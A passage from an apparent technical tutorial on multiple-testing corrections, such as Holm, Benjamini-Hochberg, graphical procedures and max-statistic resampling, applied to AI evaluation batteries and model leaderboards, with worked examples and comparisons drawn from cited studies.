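The evaluator rejects all four combinations that contain B and all four that contain D, so closed testing rejects both B and D. Bonferroni's correction applied once to the three tests would reject only B, because D's p-value of 0.021 is above 0.0167. If D's p-value had been 0.034, the evaluator would not have rejected the combination of D and F, and therefore would not have rejected D, even though 0.034 is below 0.05.

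Closed testing works because one of the combinations it tests is N, the set of all true null hypotheses. The evaluator can reject a member of N only after rejecting N itself, which happens at most 5% of the time because the test of N is valid. This holds whatever the correlation, provided the test of each combination is valid under any correlation, as Bonferroni's is.

Eight tests have 255 combinations, but the evaluator doesn't need to check each one. Among the combinations whose smallest p-value is the k-th smallest in the battery, the hardest to reject is the largest, which contains the test with that p-value and every test with a higher one. It has m − k + 1 members, so its threshold is α/(m − k + 1). These are Holm's thresholds, and the procedure stops at the first failure because a test can be rejected only if every combination containing it is rejected. In the example, C can't be rejected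 because the smallest p-value in the combination of C to H is 0.012, which is above the combination's threshold of 0.0083.

According to Hemerik, every method with strong control either is a closed testing procedure or can be improved by one. So anyone who designs a new correction is choosing a test for the combinations.

### Holm's procedure on a leaderboard

Holm's procedure helps most when a family of tests is small or the evaluator rejects a large share of its null hypotheses. In one of Hemerik's examples, a regression of house prices with 279 tests, Bonferroni's correction rejects 36 null hypotheses. Holm's procedure then raises the threshold from 0.00018 to 0.00021 but rejects no more hypotheses. In a battery of eight tests, Holm's last threshold is eight times the first.

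Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of nine language models, using their published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant: 1.3 points, 1.0 points, and the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

All three gaps had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. An adjusted p-value is the lowest significance level at which a method would still reject. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and raises any adjusted value that would fall below the one before it. These gaps had the three largest p-values of the 36, so the smallest of the three was multiplied by 3 and must have been about 0.022 originally. The other two were raised to the same adjusted value. By a normal approximation, all three original p-values lie between about 0.02 and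 0.03, so without a correction every pair of models would have counted as different.

Answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas reconstructed the data from the overall scores and used an unpaired test. A paired test would probably have more power, so Chandrahas calls three an upper bound on the number of unclear gaps. That bound holds if the questions are independent, but questions on the same subject may form clusters, which would make the true standard errors larger.

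### Testing in a fixed order

Holm's procedure orders the tests by their p-values. An evaluator who knows in advance which tests matter most can instead fix the order and run each test at the full 0.05 level, stopping at the first that does not reject. This needs no correction because the evaluator can make a false positive only if they reject the first true null hypothesis in the order; otherwise they stop there. They reject it at most 5% of the time, whatever the correlation.

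The result depends heavily on the order. If the evaluator had happened to choose the order A to H, they would reject A to E, as many as with no correction. With D, A, F, B and then the rest, they would reject D and A, stop at F, and make no claim about B despite its p-value of 0.007. With H first, they would reject nothing. Sorting the tests by their observed p-values and calling that a fixed order would be the same as not correcting.

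Testing in a fixed order works well when the tests have a natural sequence, such as easy, medium and hard versions of one kind of attack, where a gain on the hard version is unlikely without a gain on the easy one. With eight unrelated skills, one weak test near the start could end the procedure before it reaches the rest.

Graphical procedures are a compromise. Dubey and Huo describe them as a way to build a regulator's priorities into a trial. Each test starts with its own level α_i, and the levels add up to 0.05. Arrows between the tests show where a test's level goes if it rejects, with a fraction g_ij going from test i to test j. The fractions leaving a test add up to at most 1. The evaluator then works as follows:

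1. They look for any test whose p-value is at or below its current level, and stop if there is none.
2. They reject that test's null hypothesis and pass its level on, so each remaining test j gains α_i × g_ij.
3. They remove test i and redirect the arrows that led to it. The new fraction from j to k is

$$\frac{g_{jk}+g_{ji}\,g_{ik}}{1-g_{ji}\,g_{ij}}.$$

4. They go back to step 1.

Suppose D again starts with a level of 0.025 and the other seven tests with 0.0036 each. If the evaluator rejects D, its level is divided equally among the other seven. If they reject one of those seven, its level is divided equally among the rest of the seven that have not been rejected. At the start, only D's p-value is low enough to reject. Each remaining test then has 0.0036 + 0.025/7 = 0.0071, which is enough to reject A and B. The last five tests then have 0.01 each, which is below C's p-value of 0.012.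 The evaluator therefore rejects D, A and B, one more than under Holm's procedure. If D's p-value had been 0.03, they would have rejected nothing.

Every graph of this kind is a shortcut for closed testing with weighted Bonferroni tests, so it strongly controls the familywise error rate at any correlation. Holm's procedure is the graph in which all tests start with equal shares of the 0.05 and each significant test splits its share equally among the tests that remain. In a fixed-order procedure, the first test starts with the full 0.05 and, if significant, passes all of it to the next. As with simple weights, the evaluator has to draw the graph before seeing any results.

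### Methods that need positive dependence

Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. The evaluator works downwards until a p-value is at or below its threshold, then rejects the corresponding null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. With two tests and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's procedure rejects neither null hypothesis because 0.03 is above 0.025, while Hochberg's rejects both because 0.04 is below 0.05.

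Hommel's procedure is closed testing that uses R. J. Simes's test for each combination, which is more sensitive than Bonferroni's. For a combination of k tests, the Simes test rejects if the smallest p-value is at most α/k, or the second smallest is at most 2α/k, or the third is at most 3α/k, and so on. It rejects whenever Bonferroni's test does, so Hommel's procedure rejects every hypothesis that Holm's does and may reject more.

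It can also support a claim about a group of tests without rejecting any of their null hypotheses individually. Suppose three tests have p-values of 0.026, 0.03 and 0.90. Neither Holm's nor Hommel's procedure rejects any single null hypothesis. But the Simes test rejects the hypothesis that the first two nulls are both true, because 0.03 is below 0.05, and the hypothesis that all three are true, because 0.03 is below 2 × 0.05/3 = 0.033. The evaluator can therefore claim that the model has improved on at least one of the first two tests. In a genetics dataset with 4,088 tests, Hemerik rejected 54 null hypotheses individually this way and concluded with 95% confidence that at least 104 were false.

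Both procedures get their extra power from the Simes test, which can give too many false positives under some kinds of dependence. A sufficient condition for the Simes test to be valid is positive regression dependence on the true null hypotheses, usually shortened to PRDS. The condition applies to any event that stays true if p-values rise, such as "B and C both have p-values above 0.3". For any test whose null hypothesis is true, the probability of such an event, given that the test's p-value is at most x, must never fall as x grows. Roughly, a low p-value on a test with no real gain must not make high p-values on other tests more likely.

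One-sided tests with jointly normal statistics meet the condition if no statistic with a true null hypothesis is negatively correlated with any other. The running example meets it because every correlation is 0.5. A battery whose tests share items and score them in the same direction also meets it.

Negative correlations can arise quite easily, though. An evaluator might test whether each model in a series improved on the one before, using a separate sample of the same size for each model. In any three consecutive models, the middle one appears in both comparisons but with opposite signs, so their correlation is −0.5 instead of the 0.5 found earlier. If the middle model scores low by chance, its own improvement looks smaller than it is and the next model's looks larger. Mutually exclusive outcomes also produce negative correlations. If each run of an agent can end in data theft or in sabotage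 but not both, and each happens 30% of the time, the two measured rates have a correlation of −0.3/0.7 = −0.43.

With two tests, Hochberg's procedure could in theory have an error rate of 7.5% instead of 5%, but only if the p-values were related very oddly, often both falling between 0.025 and 0.05 but never both below 0.025. For two normally distributed test statistics with a correlation of −0.5, the rate is at most 5.05%. Hemerik also finds it hard to construct a case in which the Simes test fails. The practical risk of using Hochberg's procedure is therefore small, but for most batteries so is its advantage over Holm's procedure, which is valid whatever the correlation.

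### Benjamini-Hochberg and Benjamini-Yekutieli

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate. The evaluator sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most

$$\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and rejects the k null hypotheses with the smallest p-values. The threshold has a simple interpretation. If the evaluator rejects everything with a p-value up to t, they should expect at most m × t false positives, so with k rejections the false share is roughly mt/k. For D in the example, this is 8 × 0.021/4 = 0.042, which is acceptable. For E it is 8 × 0.034/5 = 0.054, which is slightly too much.

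Under positive dependence, the false discovery rate is at most α × m₀/m. Without any condition it can be higher, and a short calculation shows by how much. Consider a test with a true null hypothesis and a p-value between (j − 1)α/m and jα/m. The procedure can reject it only if there are at least j rejections in total, so it adds at most 1/j to the false share. If the p-value is uniform, it falls in that interval with probability α/m. Adding up the intervals and then the tests gives

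$$\text{false discovery rate}\le \alpha\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m\Big).$$

For eight tests the sum in brackets is 2.72, so the false discovery rate could reach 13.6%. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure divides every threshold by this sum, which keeps the rate at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other.

### Eight p-values under each method

The thresholds for the running example are:

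| Test | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm and Hochberg | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0023 |
| B | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| D | 0.021 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| E | 0.034 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
| F | 0.12 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
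| G | 0.41 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |

They lead to these lists of rejections:

| Method | Rejections | Condition on dependence | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | A, B, C, D, E | none | each true null hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of rejection |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | A, B, C, D | positive dependence | false discovery rate at most 5% |
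| Hochberg, Hommel | A, B | positive dependence | family-wise error rate at most 5% |
| Holm | A, B | none | family-wise error rate at most 5% |
| Bonferroni | A | none | family-wise error rate at most 5% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | none | none | false discovery rate at most 5% |

B is narrowly significant under Holm but not under Bonferroni, with adjusted p-values of 0.049 and 0.056. Hochberg's procedure rejects no more hypotheses than Holm's here because none of the p-values from C to H is below its threshold. Hommel's doesn't either, because those six p-values are also all above their Simes thresholds, so the Simes test cannot reject the joint null hypothesis for C to H.

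The last row is empty because the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure guards against a very unfavourable kind of dependence. With eight tests, the correction this requires outweighs the gain from controlling the false discovery rate, which is the more lenient standard. The procedure does well only when many p-values are moderately small. If all eight were 0.015, it would reject all eight hypotheses, while Holm's procedure would reject none. Holm's procedure also controls the false discovery rate without any condition, because that rate never exceeds the family-wise error rate, and it rejects more hypotheses in the table's example.

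### Whether the false discovery rate suits a safety battery

Dubey and Huo recommend strong control of the family-wise error rate for confirmatory claims, where one false claim can lead to a costly follow-up, and control of the false discovery rate for exploratory screens.

Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, ran such a screen. They had 14 language models rate invented Indian personas on personality and mental-health questionnaires, then looked for pairs of identity labels whose joint effect on the ratings differed from the sum of their separate effects. There were 738 pairs to test. To compare methods, they also built artificial datasets in which they knew the truth, planting effects of known size in some pairs. One method fitted a separate regression for each measure, with either Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg as the correction:

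| Artificial data | Planted effects found, Holm | Findings that were real, Holm | Planted effects found, Benjamini-Hochberg | Findings that were real, Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic pattern on nine scales | 78% | 92% | 89% | 64% |
| Effect on a single question | 99% | 15% | 100% | 5% |
| Answers rounded to whole numbers | 86% | 20% | 96% | 7% |

In the first row, Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects than Holm's procedure, but over a third of its findings were false, far above the 5% it is supposed to allow on average. The excess came from the p-values, because the regressions used standard errors that assume equal noise in every group. When the researchers planted no effects, Holm's procedure still reported one in 36% of the datasets with scale scores, and Benjamini-Hochberg in 38%. With individual questions, both did so in every dataset. Standard errors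 that allow for unequal noise reduced the rate for Bonferroni's correction from 36% to 9% with scale scores and from 100% to 3% with individual questions, but Rahul and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg with them. The table therefore shows the direction of the trade-off between the two methods but not its normal size.

In the earlier case of eight tests with valid p-values, where only the gains on A to E are real, testing each at 0.05 gave a family-wise error rate of 14%. Benjamini-Hochberg lowers it only to 11%, and Holm lowers it to 5%. The false discovery rate under Benjamini-Hochberg is 1.9%, but the family-wise rate of 11% is the relevant one if a rejection on F alone would make the developer delay a release.

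Adding easy tests on which the new model is certain to show a gain can change whether the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds another test significant. With two such tests added, E's p-value of 0.034 becomes the seventh smallest of ten, and its threshold rises from 0.031 to 0.035, making the result significant. Holm's procedure rejects the null hypotheses for the two easy tests first, then applies the same thresholds to A to H as before.

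The best argument for Benjamini-Hochberg is that it misses fewer real dangers. But an evaluator can get the same benefit by accepting a higher family-wise error rate, like the 20% considered earlier. In the example, Holm's procedure also rejects A to D at a level of 0.11, and it adds E at 0.20. The evaluator has to choose the level before seeing the p-values, because a level picked afterward to include E no longer guarantees that error rate.

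## Corrections that use the correlation

Holm's procedure allows for the worst case, in which no two tests give a false positive together. An evaluator who can estimate how often the false positives of tests A to H coincide can use a higher p-value threshold and still keep the family-wise error rate at 5%.

### The max-statistic method

An evaluator makes at least one false positive exactly when the largest test statistic among the true null hypotheses is above the threshold. So the evaluator needs to know how large the largest statistic tends to be when nothing has improved. The max-statistic method finds this out by simulation:

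1. The evaluator calculates the eight test statistics from the real data.
2. They generate, say, 10,000 artificial sets of results in which no test has a real gain. They resample all eight tests together, so that the errors stay correlated as they are in the real data, and recalculate all eight statistics each time.
3. They record the largest of the eight statistics in each set.
4. They take the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold.
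5. They reject every null hypothesis whose real test statistic is above the threshold.
6. They delete the rejected tests from every artificial set and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the rest. They stop when a round rejects nothing.

An evaluator who stops after the first round is using the single-step version. The full procedure, called the step-down version, improves on it in the same way that Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni's correction.

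An exercise in Hemerik's textbook is small enough to solve by hand. It has three tests, a level of 20% and only five sets of results, of which the real data count as one:

| | Real data | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Test 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Test 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Largest | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

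At a level of 20%, the threshold is the fourth smallest of the five maxima, 6.2. Only test 2 is above it. Without test 2, the maxima are 6.2, 6.0, 4.4, 5.7 and 4.4, so the threshold falls to 6.0 and the method also rejects the null hypothesis for test 1. That leaves test 3, whose value of 3.5 is below its threshold of 4.4. The single-step version therefore rejects one null hypothesis, and the step-down version rejects two. At the 5% level, the method needs at least 20 sets to reject anything, and in practice evaluators use thousands.

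The later rounds don't add to the error rate. Until a true null hypothesis is rejected, each round takes its maximum over all the tests whose null hypotheses are true, and possibly some others, so its threshold is at least the 95th percentile of the largest statistic among the true null hypotheses. The first false positive can therefore happen only if that largest statistic is above its own 95th percentile, which has a probability of at most 5%. Hemerik proves that the method is also a form of closed testing. Each combination of tests gets its own threshold from the same artificial sets.

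### The eight tests at different correlations

If the test statistics are jointly normal and every pair has the same correlation, an evaluator can calculate the thresholds without simulation. The table gives them as p-values. The last column shows the power at the first threshold for a test that has 80% power at the uncorrected 0.05 level.

| Method | First threshold | Threshold in the last round | Rejections | Power at the first threshold |
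|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.00625 | none | A | 50% |
| Max-statistic, correlation 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0085 | A, B | 50% |
| Max-statistic, correlation 0.5 | 0.0086 | 0.0109 | A, B | 54% |
| Max-statistic, correlation 0.8 | 0.0147 | 0.019 | A, B, C | 62% |
| Max-statistic, correlation 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.032 | A, B, C, D | 71% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the method rejects the same two null hypotheses as Holm's procedure. It does not reject C's because the p-value of 0.012 is slightly above the second-round threshold of 0.0109. For a single test, raising the threshold from 0.00625 to 0.0086 adds about as much power as running 7% more items. At a correlation of 0.8, the corresponding increase adds about as much power as running 22% more items, which may save an evaluator a substantial amount of money if each item is a long simulated attack.

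The first threshold also gives confidence limits that are all correct together at least 95% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the lower limit for A's gain is 8.5 − 2.38 × 3.23 = 0.8 points, compared with 0.4 under the Bonferroni correction.

These thresholds depend on an estimated correlation. If the true correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the second-round threshold would rise just above 0.012 and the evaluator would reject C too. Forty scenarios are too few to distinguish 0.5 from 0.6, so the evaluator should not rely heavily on a rejection that depends on the difference. For normal statistics, assuming too low a correlation only makes the threshold stricter, so a cautious evaluator can use the lowest plausible value.

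### Westfall and Young's permutations

The main versions of the method differ in how they simulate results with no real gain. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 version uses permutations. When two models attempt the same items, the evaluator tosses a coin for each independent group of items, such as an attack scenario, and on heads swaps the two models' scores on everything in that group. The swap has to apply to every test that uses the group, to preserve the correlation between tests. This amounts to running the sign-flip test on all eight tests at once.

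The permutations require that swapping the models not change the joint distribution of results across all tests whose null hypotheses are true. If this holds, the error rate is at most 5% even with few items, and no large-sample approximation is needed.

Two models can be equally capable on average without being interchangeable, though. Suppose a test has 40 scenarios of at least five items each. In each scenario, the new model gains one item with probability 5/6 and loses five with probability 1/6, so its average gain is zero. In about 8% of repetitions, the new model loses items in three or fewer scenarios, and the sign-flip test at the 5% level then wrongly rejects equality. The test swaps the two models' results within scenarios, which treats a loss of five items as if it could equally have been a gain of five, although such a gain never happens. Separate pass-or-fail items with one run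 each don't have this problem, because an average gain of zero then means that gains and losses are equally likely.

Permutations can also fail when an evaluator compares three or more models by shuffling all their scores together. If one model is much better, the shuffling mixes its scores into the comparison of the other two, and the shuffled results for that comparison no longer resemble the real ones. *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled* (Halle, Djurovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual condition, subset pivotality, which requires that the joint distribution of the statistics for the true null hypotheses not depend on whether the other null hypotheses are true. A battery that compares one model with its predecessor avoids this problem because every swap involves the same two models.

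When many variables are closely related, permutation methods can gain far more than the eight tests suggest. One of Hemerik's examples uses data on only five car models to test which of ten features, such as weight or engine size, are associated with fuel economy. There are 120 ways to permute five cars, and the smallest p-value for any single feature is 1/60. Bonferroni's correction multiplies this by ten, to 1/6, so it rejects nothing at Hemerik's 10% level, while the max-statistic method rejects two null hypotheses. In a larger dataset on riboflavin (a vitamin) production, the max-statistic method rejects 74 and Holm's procedure rejects 53.

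### Romano and Wolf's bootstrap

Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's 2005 version uses the bootstrap. The evaluator draws groups of items with replacement, as when estimating the correlation matrix, and recalculates each gain, then subtracts the gain in the real data and divides by the standard error in the bootstrap sample. The subtraction makes the average gain roughly zero, so each bootstrap sample shows how far the statistics might stray when nothing has improved. This method does not require the two models to be interchangeable.

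A faster variant, the multiplier bootstrap, leaves the sample as it is and gives each group c a random weight w_c with mean 0 and variance 1. If D_cj is again group c's summed deviation from test j's average difference, the artificial statistic is

$$T_j^* = \frac{\sum_c w_c D_{cj}}{\sqrt{\sum_c D_{cj}^2}}.$$

All eight tests use the same weights, so the artificial statistics have exactly the correlations that the evaluator would estimate from the data.

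*Debiased and Simultaneous Inference for Heterogeneous Factorial Effect Modifiers* (2026), a paper on experiments that vary several factors at once, combines this variant with the step-down procedure. It also shows how to focus on part of a family of tests. An evaluator who decides in advance to test only A to D can take the maximum over those four, which raises the first threshold to about 0.015 at a correlation of 0.5. But also testing E to H this way, at a separate 5%, would break the guarantee for the whole battery, because the chance of at least one false positive could reach 10%.

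Romano and Wolf's version is only approximately valid, and the approximation needs many independent groups. It is poor when the models rarely differ. If they differ on three of 30 items, about 4% of bootstrap samples contain none of the three (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). In those samples, the gain and its standard error are both zero, so the statistic is undefined. In other samples, the standard error is tiny and the statistic becomes very large. The threshold may depend on how the software handles such cases.

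A test with 20 items produces extreme statistics more often than one with 500, so when a battery includes both, the smaller test can supply most of the maximum values and make the threshold too strict for the larger one. An evaluator can avoid this by converting the statistics to p-values and recording the smallest p-value in each set instead of the largest statistic.

### The effective number of tests

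Geneticists often test hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for a link to one disease, and resampling that many tests is slow. Several of them have therefore proposed a shortcut. They estimate how many independent tests would need the same correction as the correlated ones, and use that number in place of the real one. If a per-test level α₁ gives a family-wise error rate of α, the effective number of tests is

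$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-\alpha_1)}.$$

For the eight tests at a correlation of 0.5, α₁ is 0.0086 and the effective number of tests is 5.9. The effective number changes with the error rate, so no formula that uses only the correlation matrix can be right for every rate. It is 6.7 for a family-wise rate of 1%, and about 5 if the evaluator runs each test at 0.05.

The best-known formula, published by Dale Nyholt in 2004, uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. These are the variances of the uncorrelated components into which the eight statistics can be split. If the tests are independent, all eight eigenvalues are 1. If they are copies, one eigenvalue is 8 and the rest are 0. Nyholt's formula interpolates between the two cases:

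$$M_{\text{eff}} = 1+(m-1)\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)}{m}\right).$$

At a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 4.5 and the other seven are 0.5. Their sample variance is (3.5² + 7 × 0.5²)/7 = 2, so the effective number of tests is 1 + 7 × (1 − 2/8) = 6.25. The per-test level is then 1 − 0.95^(1/6.25) = 0.0082, and the family-wise error rate is 4.8%.

Halle and colleagues describe several rival formulas. One by Li and Ji counts 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1 and adds the fractional part of every eigenvalue. Galwey's squares the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of the eigenvalues. Gao's counts how many eigenvalues it takes to explain 99.5% of the variation. For the same eight tests they give:

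| Formula | Effective number | Per-test level | Actual family-wise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 8 | 0.0064 | 3.8% |
| Nyholt | 6.25 | 0.0082 | 4.8% |
| Galwey | 6.25 | 0.0082 | 4.8% |
| Li and Ji | 5 | 0.0102 | 5.8% |

Nyholt's formula works well here partly because the example is so regular. It depends only on the average squared correlation between tests, which can be misleading. When every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives 1.7 effective tests instead of the correct 1.9, and the error rate rises to 5.6%. For two unrelated sets of four identical tests, it gives 5, although there are only two distinct tests, so the correction is much too strict.

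Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation. This is harmless in genetics, where tests are usually two-sided, but it can cause problems with one-sided tests. For two one-sided tests with a correlation of −0.8, the formula gives an effective number of 1.36 and a per-test level of 0.037. False positives on the two tests almost never coincide, so the family-wise error rate is about 7.4%. Using simulated and real genetic data, Halle and colleagues found that methods based on an effective number do not in general control the family-wise error rate.

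The result also depends on the choice of matrix. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* lists several measures of association that researchers can put into these formulas. An evaluator has to use the sampling correlation. If an evaluator instead used Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 across models, Nyholt's formula would give 3.6 effective tests for a battery of eight. Correcting for only 3.6 tests would give a family-wise error rate of 10.7% if the eight tests had separate items and runs.

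Measures of redundancy are an even worse substitute. Sha and Zhao's effective dimension is 2.9 for the eight tests at a correlation of 0.5. Dividing 0.05 by it gives a threshold of 0.017 and a family-wise error rate of about 9%. The dimension is low because the largest component accounts for over half the variance, but the other seven components still vary, and any of them can make a single test significant.

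The shortcut offers little for a battery. Halle and colleagues note that numerical integration can find the exact threshold for up to about 1,000 jointly normal statistics, and for eight it takes almost no time. Its advantage is that the shortcut applies one threshold to every test, so confidence intervals agree with the decisions. Schultzberg and colleagues chose Nyholt's formula for this reason when looking for a less strict correction for product experiments. In their simulations, it brought error rates and power closer to the targets, but only for some patterns of correlation. The single-step max-statistic method also gives intervals that agree with the decisions.

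### Simulations with four models

Most of the evidence on how these corrections perform in AI evaluation comes from comparisons of many models on the same items. In August 2026, Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, and tested all six pairs of models at the 5% level. At least one test gave a false positive in 19.2% of the simulations without correction and in 4.2% with the Bonferroni correction. Six independent tests would have had an uncorrected rate of 26.5%.

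Mandujano Reyes attributes the gap to positive correlation between the pairwise tests, but the correlation can also be negative. Two comparisons that share a model have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, however similar the models' answers are. Because the tests are two-sided, either sign makes false positives coincide. For four equally good models, theory gives an uncorrected rate of about 20%, which agrees with the simulation.

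In the same paper's comparison of six models on MMLU-Pro, the best and worst are only 5.3 points apart. Of the 15 pairwise differences, five are significant at the 5% level without correction and three after Bonferroni's or Holm's correction. The third is borderline. In a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the questions vary in difficulty, the difference between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B has a p-value of 0.0034, and Bonferroni's threshold for 15 tests is 0.0033. A max-statistic threshold for all pairs of six models would be about 0.0044, so using the correlation would make this difference significant, though few readers would want to base much on so small a margin.

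### Eleven corrections compared

Arawjo's simulations for the evalstats package are much broader. They compare eleven ways of handling multiple p-values, including no correction at all, for 3, 5, 10 or 20 models tested on 15 to 1,000 shared items. In this comparison, power is the share of simulations in which the truly best model differs significantly from every other. The averages for five of the eleven are:

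| Correction | Pass or fail: errors | Pass or fail: power | Scores from 0 to 1: errors | Scores from 0 to 1: power | Ratings from 1 to 5: errors | Ratings from 1 to 5: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% | 2.9% | 38.2% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% | 2.9% | 39.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% | 2.9% | 40.5% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
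| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% | 4.8% | 40.6% |

Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's by using the logical relations between hypotheses instead of the correlation between tests. Four models form six pairs, each with the null hypothesis that its two models are equal. If at least one pair differs, at most three of the other null hypotheses can be true, as when three models are equal and the fourth is not. After the first rejection, the evaluator can therefore compare the next p-value with 0.05/3 instead of Holm's 0.05/5.

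Arawjo recommends Romano and Wolf's version for 30 or more items, unless any of the compared models has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. In that case, or with fewer than 30 items, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure. With such lopsided data and few items, the Romano-Wolf error rate can be too high. In small samples from real benchmarks, it was 7.8% with 10 items and 4.6% with 15. The error rate of Westfall and Young's version stayed close to 5% on average, but reached 6.9% for simulated pass-or-fail scores with 50 items. Arawjo also rejects this version because it is slow, though half a second of computing hardly matters for a single battery.

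The table supports the resampling methods less strongly than this recommendation suggests. On average, Romano and Wolf's version has almost the same power as Shaffer's procedure and only about one percentage point more than Holm's. The error rates also come from simulations in which all the models are equal, which test only weak control. In those simulations, even the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a family-wise error rate of 2.5% to 3.5%, although it does not control that rate in general.

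Arawjo advises against using the bootstrap maximum for confidence intervals when there are fewer than 100 items. In simulations with pass-or-fail scores where some models really differed, its intervals were all correct together only 86% of the time on average, and 3% in the worst setting. Intervals widened by Šidák's correction, which treats the tests as independent, were all correct together 98% of the time on average and 93% in the worst setting. Part of the difference arises because the Šidák version starts from the Bonett–Price interval, while the bootstrap maximum starts from a bootstrap interval.

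### Confidence sets for the best model

The max-statistic idea can also show which models on a leaderboard might be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery* uses a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which compares each model with its strongest rival and keeps every model that is not significantly worse. A bootstrap on the shared items sets the threshold for all the comparisons together, so the set contains the truly best model at least 95% of the time.

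On data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the model with the highest score was truly the best in 0% to 58% of repetitions. The 95% confidence sets contained between 8 and 35 models. The paper compares the 0% to 58% with a "nominal 95%", but sorting models by score carries no 95% guarantee. The top-scoring model can also be a good choice despite these low figures. If ten models were equally good except for one with a tiny advantage, the top scorer would be the best only about one time in ten, but it would be almost as good the rest of the time.

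*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) proposes the zoom correction, which gives smaller sets of this kind than standard simultaneous intervals in all but one of the paper's problems. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of models, the correction narrows the candidates to a single model under one of two scoring methods.

The largest observed gain in a battery probably overstates the true gain, which is a form of the winner's curse. If the new model is no better at anything and every test has a standard error of 3.23 points, the largest of eight gains averages 4.6 points when the tests are independent and 3.3 points when their correlation is 0.5. An evaluator who reports only A's gain of 8.5 points should therefore include the corrected lower limit of 0.8 points, not the uncorrected 3.2.

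### From leaderboards to batteries

These studies compare many models on one set of items, while a battery runs one model, or one pair, on several different tests. The max-statistic calculation is the same, but the source of the correlation is different. On a leaderboard, any two comparisons that share a model are correlated, and there can be a huge number of comparisons. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), for example, applies both Holm's and Romano and Wolf's procedures to 395 models, which have 77,815 pairs. Eight tests with separate items and runs have almost no sampling correlation, so the max-statistic threshold is 0.0064 instead of 0.00625. Unless the tests share items, scenarios or human scores, Holm's procedure is simpler and nearly as powerful.

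Shaffer's procedure has no advantage over Holm's in a battery. A gain on test A does not determine whether the null hypotheses for tests B to H are true, so any combination of them can be true and the two procedures become the same. An evaluator with fewer than 30 items per test should therefore use Holm's procedure where Arawjo recommends Shaffer's.

The failures with rare outcomes do apply to batteries, and they may matter more there than on leaderboards. A model often passes very few of the hardest tasks in a dangerous-capability test. If the old model passed three of 200 tasks and the new one passed eight, the sample would seem large enough, but Arawjo's rule would still exclude the Romano-Wolf method.

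All these corrections also depend on p-values much smaller than 0.05, where approximations tend to be least accurate. *Mind the Cap* (2026), a study of how well language models reason in different languages, is closer to a battery because it applies Holm's procedure to a fixed family of six different tests. A calibration check with 250 groups of items found slightly too many false positives at the strictest threshold, 0.05/6 = 0.0083, so the study multiplies every p-value by 1.3, a factor fixed in advance. After this adjustment, the false-positive rate at that threshold was 0.92%, within simulation error of the 0.83% target.

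The same precaution would raise B's p-value in the example from 0.007 to 0.0091. Holm's procedure would then reject only A, because B's threshold is 0.0071. The max-statistic method at a correlation of 0.5 would still reject B, because B's threshold in the second round would be about 0.0096.

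## When the number of tests is uncertain

Every correction described so far assumes that the evaluator knows how many tests the family contains. In practice, a planned test may fail to run, or someone may leave a test out of the report, add one later, or stop testing as soon as a result looks good. How much these changes could raise the error rate depends mainly on whether the results influenced them.

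### Planned tests that produce no result

The publisher of tests F, G and H might withdraw them because their answer keys are wrong. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand financial price charts, lists other reasons a run might end: budget limits, interim results and providers retiring a model.

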